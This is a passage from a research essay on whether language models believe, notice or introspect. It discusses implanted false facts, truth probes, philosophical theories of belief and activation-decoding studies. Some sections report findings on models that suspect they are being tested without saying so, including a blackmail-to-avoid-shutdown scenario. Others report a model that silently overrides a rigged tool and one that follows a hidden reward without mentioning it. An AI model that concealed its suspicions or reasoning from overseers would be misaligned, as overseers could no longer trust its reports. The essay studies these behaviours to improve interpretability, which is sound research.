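| Ordinary truth probe | Classified as true | Classified as true |
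| Stricter probe | Separable from real facts | Separable, except for the most plausible facts |

Models given the false temperature in their prompt could apply it to a problem several steps removed and then abandon it when challenged. We would expect this from acceptance, which means answering as if a claim were true without believing it. Search results also reach a model as text in its input, so these prompted models are the closer comparison for a model that has just searched.

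Fine-tuning produced something more like belief, though not always. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. An attitude that changes with the task looks more like acceptance than belief, even though the claim was in the model's weights.

The ordinary probe classified false facts given in the prompt as true and the real facts they replaced as false, which seems to show that the model believed them. The stricter probe searched for any single direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true facts implanted in the same way. It failed to find one only for some facts implanted by fine-tuning, namely all five about events after the cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. Some of the features the probe relied on respond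 to hypothetical scenarios, so models may represent certain implanted facts partly as suppositions. Slocum and colleagues caution that the probe may instead have picked up quirks of the synthetic documents, which contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

Sutradhar and Roger tested whether a model attributes a fact to its prompt. They placed false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. Before further training, the model almost always named the prompt as its source when it used such a fact. On simple questions, it used the fact without naming the prompt in 9 percent of replies, compared with 86 percent after training on documents about 10,000 other false facts.

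They also used a lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers. In the untrained model, these words were much stronger when the prompt asserted the false fact than when it didn't mention it. After training, they were no stronger for the false fact than for true ones. So the untrained model seems to have answered as if the statements were true while its activations still marked them as false.

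That conflicts with Slocum and colleagues' finding that an ordinary probe classifies prompted facts as true. The difference may come from the prompts, since Slocum and colleagues used elaborate, persuasive ones, while Sutradhar and Roger's contained a bare statement. The models also differed greatly in size, and a probe and a lens may not detect the same thing.

A weak signal of falsity would prove little for claims about events after a model's training cutoff, because the model could accept a report of an unknown event without believing or disbelieving it. In Slocum and colleagues' study, models declined to answer 50 percent of open-ended questions about a post-cutoff event, citing their cutoff. After fine-tuning on documents about the event, they still declined 20 percent for the same reason.

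### Tests for a model that has just searched

None of these studies tested what a model does with a true report it found for itself. Researchers could adapt three of the studies' tests to check this.

After a model reads that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the researchers could ask it for a timeline of AI models, or for the number of months since the release, without mentioning the search. If the model leaves Fable 5.1 out of the timeline, it probably used the report only to answer the earlier question. If it includes the release, the result is less informative, because Slocum and colleagues' prompted models also used false facts in tasks several steps removed from those facts.

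One test is whether the model keeps its answer when challenged. In Sutradhar and Roger's version, the user asks whether the model is sure, then states that authoritative references contradict its answer. A model that believes a news report should not give it up just because the user asserts the opposite, though it should if the user produces a correction from the newspaper that published it. The researchers would also need to challenge facts the model learned in training. Tran found that models abandon many of those under pressure too, so giving in doesn't prove that a model never believed a claim.

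The researchers could test whether the claim still affects the model's answers later in the conversation by changing the subject for twenty messages and then asking something that depends on the report. They could also check which verb tenses the model uses for recent years, since a date in the prompt often barely changes the year it assumes by association. A search doesn't change the model's weights, so what it learns won't carry over to a new conversation unless the program saves it. That doesn't rule out belief, since a person with severe memory loss can believe a newspaper for an hour.

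All three tests need a comparison with open pretence. The researchers could give a second copy of the model the same reports and tell it that they come from a novel. If both copies used the reports equally widely and gave them up equally easily, the researchers would have no reason to say that the copy that had searched believed them. If that copy kept using the reports when the second copy went back to what it had learned in training, the first copy's attitude would be closer to belief.

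Whether the model names its source is a less useful test here, because careful people say "according to the BBC" even about things they fully believe, and developers train models to cite the pages they find. The test also becomes less useful if developers train on it. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for using false facts without mentioning the prompt, and they acknowledge that this may have taught it to stop mentioning the prompt without changing how much it believed them. Similarly, training Gemini not to describe search results as satire could make its displayed reasoning more sensible without changing its attitude to the results.

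## In what sense, if any, has the model noticed?

Some models notice an invented city at least in the sense that an internal signal about the name helps cause the reply. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model also believes anything about the city, partly because they disagree about what the word "belief" is for. It is a separate question whether the sentence "I noticed that this city does not exist" describes anything that happened inside the model.

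### Predicting words and finding things out

Shanahan argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a language model on its own has no beliefs about the world, because it only computes which words are likely to come next. It does this whether someone asks who first walked on the Moon or where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, even though only the first question is about the real world. Shanahan concludes that knowing "Burundi" is the likely next word after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is. A model can contain that fact without believing it, just as an encyclopedia contains facts without believing them.

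According to Shanahan, a language model can't change a belief in the light of evidence from the world. A system that regularly consulted Wikipedia and corrected itself would be a better candidate for having beliefs, although the model at its core would still only predict words. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that the argument is about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", not about metaphysics. The word fits a chatbot better than a bare model, fits systems that can see images or retrieve web pages better still, and fits robots best of these. Its original use is in situations such as when somebody walks over to a pot, looks to see whether it is full of water, and speaks accordingly.

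On Shanahan's view, a chatbot that denies the existence of Norminsk, the invented city, without searching has not found anything out, however reliable its internal signal may be. A system that looks up the release of Claude Fable 5.1, which came after its training cutoff, and then rejects the October date has done something more like looking into the pot. It has the better claim to have noticed something, even if both replies are correct.

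Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) object in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that Shanahan infers how a system works from what its training rewards. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they came to track the truth about some things because that helped them do so. Training a model to predict text could likewise lead it to track the truth. This is a strong objection to Shanahan's 2022 claim that a model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. Experiments that changed a model's verdict by altering its activations suggest that these mechanisms can be sensitive to truth, at least for simple facts.

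Shanahan could answer that the activations are sensitive only to what people have written. If every text had put Palembang in the Dominican Republic, the model would treat that falsehood as true and could not check it. But a prisoner whose only book was a faulty atlas would be in much the same position, and we would still say the prisoner had a false belief. The remaining difference is that the prisoner could check the atlas after being released, so the argument again depends on what a whole system can do.

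### Four tests for an inner belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for an internal representation that deserves to be called belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and probability, and rewording a statement doesn't change it.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
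- **Use:** the model relies on it. If researchers push "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should give worse advice about what to carry in the rain.

The truth directions for statements like the one about Palembang meet the first criterion well and the others to varying degrees. The criteria are harder to apply to Norminsk, because they concern an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, and the features for unfamiliar names respond to the name. "Norminsk is in Jamoates" and "Norminsk is not in Jamoates" contain the same two unfamiliar names, so these features can't supply the opposite tags that coherence requires.

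A belief that Norminsk does not exist would have to appear somewhere else, perhaps as a low reading from a truth probe on "There is a city called Norminsk". Coherence would then also require a low reading on "Norminsk has a mayor". GPT-OSS 20B, which denied that invented things existed and then told users where to find them, would probably fail on coherence or use.

For the release date of Claude Fable 5.1, a model without search can't be expected to have a true belief, so the accuracy test doesn't apply. Coherence still does, because checking it doesn't require knowing the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is that the number of stars in the Milky Way must be even or odd, although nobody knows which. Similarly, a coherent model's probabilities should satisfy

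P(released on September 1, 2026) ≤ P(released in September 2026) ≤ P(released in 2026)

A model could meet this condition without any idea of the date. Researchers could also test accuracy once the model has read Anthropic's announcement. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model may update its beliefs temporarily within a conversation, but do not say how stable those beliefs must be.

Uniformity is the easiest of the four to challenge because, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge, it is included partly for the researchers' convenience. A model might track truth about cities in one way and truth about numbers in another. They grant that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of truth. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue more generally that language models satisfy key conditions of several philosophical theories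 of representation.

### What is the model disposed to do?

Perhaps what happens inside the model doesn't matter to whether it has noticed. Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that believing plaid dungarees are hideous consists in being disposed to say so, to avoid buying them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and so on. On this view, belief is like extraversion. Anyone with the right pattern of dispositions is an extravert, whatever kind of brain produces that pattern.

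For AI systems, Schwitzgebel sets feelings aside and defines "belief*", with an asterisk. Roughly, a language model has a belief* that P if it

1. consistently affirms P in answer to direct questions;
2. often affirms P when it bears on another question;
3. rarely denies P or claims not to know;
4. draws the obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs*;
5. keeps doing all this unless it receives new evidence against P.

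Schwitzgebel thought that models in early 2025 came close for facts like Paris being the capital of France, but not in general. Asked which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron at the start of one reply and cobalt at the end. (Cobalt is correct.)

In PhantomBench, GPT-OSS 20B met the first of these conditions but failed the second, because it accepted most of the invented events, works and places once a question assumed that they existed. Qwen 3 14B mostly rejected them whether or not the question assumed that they existed, which is much closer to a belief* that they don't exist. Two models can therefore give the same answer about Norminsk even though only one has the belief*.

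A model without search should have no belief* about the release date of Claude Fable 5.1. If it consistently declines to confirm either date, it is disposed to suspend judgement, which is the right response to its evidence. After a search, it might acquire a belief* that lasts as long as the conversation.

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) reject Schwitzgebel's dispositional account of belief. One worry about applying the account to AI is that the right behaviour can have the wrong cause. A program with a list of every name in PhantomBench could refuse to discuss any of them and look just like a model that recognises invented names. Schwitzgebel can reply that the program's dispositions include what it would do with names that aren't on the list, so a wider test would expose it. That is correct in principle, but researchers observe only a sample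 of a model's dispositions, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

### A log of the model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants to identify attitudes such as belief, desire and supposition from a system's internal workings. He distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a neural network would encode in its weights, from occurrent judgements, which are active at a particular moment and would be in its activations. Noticing happens at a particular moment, so it belongs with occurrent judgements. A model's weights can encode Palembang's location long before anybody asks about it. They contain nothing about Norminsk in particular, so a judgement about Norminsk has to arise while the model processes the name.

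Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a question about Norminsk, such a log might contain any of these entries:

- Judge (credence 0.95): there is no city called Norminsk.
- Judge (credence 0.95): I have no record of a city called Norminsk.
- Suppose: there is a city called Norminsk.

The third entry could explain why a model answers a question about the city's location. All three entries involve nearly the same concepts, and current methods are better at finding concepts than whole propositions. A sparse autoencoder might show that features for cities and unfamiliar names are active without showing which entry is correct. Researchers can train a probe for one proposition, but they have to choose that proposition in advance, and the probe may not distinguish a belief from a supposition.

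Two philosophical theories of representation favour reading the model's internal state as "I have no record" over "there is no such city". One holds that a state represents whatever it normally correlates with, and the features for unfamiliar names correlate with an inability to recall facts, not with non-existence. The other holds that what a state represents depends on what the system uses it for, and the main known effect of these features is to promote a refusal. If the unfamiliar name belonged to a model released after the training cutoff, only "I have no record" would be true.

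Chalmers avoids the common objection that a computer program has no mind, and therefore no attitudes, by defining generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. By this definition, even a thermostat can represent the temperature and have a goal. In the talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he uses the term "quasi-beliefs" for what language models have. A spelling checker that underlines "Norminsk" might then also count as judging that it has no record of the word. Chalmers could accept this, because he cares about how much an attitude explains. A model's judgement could explain a refusal, a request for another spelling and a decision to search, while the spelling checker's explains only one red line.

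### Is "I noticed" a report of anything?

People often write about noticing things, so a model could learn to produce the sentence "I noticed that this city does not exist" without any matching internal event. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not have needed such an event to refuse. Refusal was its default, and a familiar name switched it off, so for Norminsk the refusal could have stayed on. "I don't recognise that name" would describe this better than "I noticed that this city does not exist".

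Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary of Lindsey's injection experiments, gives an example. The researchers recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. They then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. The model replied that it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. Without the injection, it replied that it detected nothing.

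The researchers counted a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own words. When they compared models, they also subtracted false alarms on trials without an injection. Even the best models failed in most trials. Weak injections went undetected, and strong ones caused confused replies. For example, when the concept was "dust", the model replied that there was "a tiny speck".

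In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply to a question about a crooked painting, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually apologised and called it an accident. But when they also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before that reply, it accepted the word as intentional and made up a story to explain it. The text was the same both times, so the change in activations must have caused the different answer.

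The injection may only have made bread seem relevant to the conversation, so this result doesn't show that the model remembered an intention. The invented story also shows that one reply can combine a claim that depends on an internal state with an explanation that doesn't. Anthropic suspects that several narrow mechanisms produce these results, rather than a general ability to introspect.

Researchers could adapt the bread test to unfamiliar names. They could insert "I have no record of Surat" into a model's reply and ask whether it meant to say that. They could then repeat the test after adding the direction for unfamiliar names to the activations at "Surat". If the model said it meant the sentence only the second time, its report would depend on the signal that normally makes it refuse.

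### Suspicions that the model does not state

Researchers can also bypass the model's own account. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system that translates activations into text. They started from two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

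1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction 1. The systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions consist of ordinary sentences, and nobody has to choose a proposition in advance, so they come closer to Chalmers's log than a probe does.

One of their examples is a good candidate for noticing without flagging. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and they mentioned incorrectness and deception only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers therefore think the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

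A separate method, which traces how features affect the output, showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. This confirms that both numbers were present and that the model relied more on its own number. It is weaker evidence that the model represented the two as conflicting.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In one simulation, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one transcript, it refused and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." The paper reports signs of such suspicion in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never stated it. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified,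 a set of programming problems, and below 1 percent in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of suspicion changed when it should. Pushing the activations towards awareness of being tested raised the measure in all six evaluations, and pushing them the other way lowered it. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for instance turning an exam question about a chemical into a message from somebody who had just made it. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven.

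These checks support comparisons between conditions better than they support the percentages themselves. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any one of them showed suspicion. If descriptions wrongly did so for 0.5 percent of tokens, and these errors were independent, the share of transcripts counted by mistake would be

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

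The very low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that errors are much less common there than this, but they could be more common in text that looks like a test. Some descriptions also just named the benchmark, and recognising a familiar type of problem doesn't amount to suspecting that one is being watched.

### How far can we trust the decoded text?

The descriptions are often wrong about details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared such claims with the original texts and found that broad claims about the subject were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. If the descriptions referred to an unfamiliar place at every token of a question about Norminsk, that would therefore be better evidence than one vivid sentence about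 searching a mental map.

Researchers can't check a description of a model's thoughts against an original text, but they can test whether what it describes affects the output. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions of its thoughts so that even numbers were penalised, converted the old and new versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change.

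The description evidently captured something that influenced the answer. It is less certain that words like "feels" or "suspects" fit the underlying state. The verbalizer learned its vocabulary from people describing people, and a description can help reconstruct an activation without being literally true. The verbalizer's descriptions are best treated as hypotheses to test by other means.

The method could also help when a statement concerns events after the model's training cutoff. After a search, a model may correctly report that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Descriptions of its activations might suggest whether it treats the announcement as news or as part of a simulation, which is how Gemini treated its own search results in its displayed reasoning.

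### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

When a person asserts something, listeners normally assume the person believes it. The philosopher G. E. Moore illustrated this with sentences like "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining". Such a sentence can easily be true, because it often rains without the speaker believing it, but asserting it is absurd. If models connect asserting with believing, they should treat these sentences as odd for the same reason.

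In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested twelve models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. In one example, a person called Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, the models judged such sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences did not make the models more willing to accept them.

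In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, so Robin no longer asserts that the gate is closed. This change raised the share of Moore's sentences that the models accepted by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 points for ordinary sentences. The models were therefore responding to the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it aloud.

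To find out whether the models reason about what Robin believes, the researchers asked how likely she was to say each of four sentences in twelve situations. They also asked the reverse, how likely each situation was given what she had said. By Bayes' rule, the answers should be related:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, hearing her say it should rule that situation out. Most models failed this test. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for something true but believes the opposite. For example, she has read an engineering report that a glass walkway is safe but is convinced that it isn't. Many models ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe that" in this situation, but didn't rule out the situation when told she had said it. With reasoning switched on, such mismatches affected 27 to 58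 percent of the situations in which they could occur, depending on the model family.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. Consistent with this, the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their reasoning texts. But the models' answers as listeners are defensible in the walkway case. The researchers define the ideal listener using one philosophical account, on which people may assert whatever their evidence justifies, so Robin could say the sentence. The inconsistency shows that the models did not apply one rule throughout, which is a less serious failing than not understanding assertion. The study also left out the largest commercial models.

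All of these questions were about Robin, and a model could understand that people assert what they believe even if its own assertions had some other source. Tran's small model usually rejected the wrong answers it had adopted under pressure when asked whether they were true, which is close to Moore's paradox spread over two replies. This is more direct evidence about a model's own assertions. A model's statement that Norminsk does not exist is therefore not enough to show that the model believes it, even in Schwitzgebel's sense with the asterisk.

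### Felt awareness

None of this evidence shows whether a model experiences anything when it flags a statement as false. Schwitzgebel thinks this matters to whether the model has beliefs, because the feelings of surprise or doubt that go with a belief are part of what we care about when we attribute one. On his view, a system with no experiences could at best be an in-between case of belief, however well it behaved. Chalmers thinks it might one day be possible to log a system's experiences, but only with a scientific theory of how physical or computational processes give rise to consciousness.
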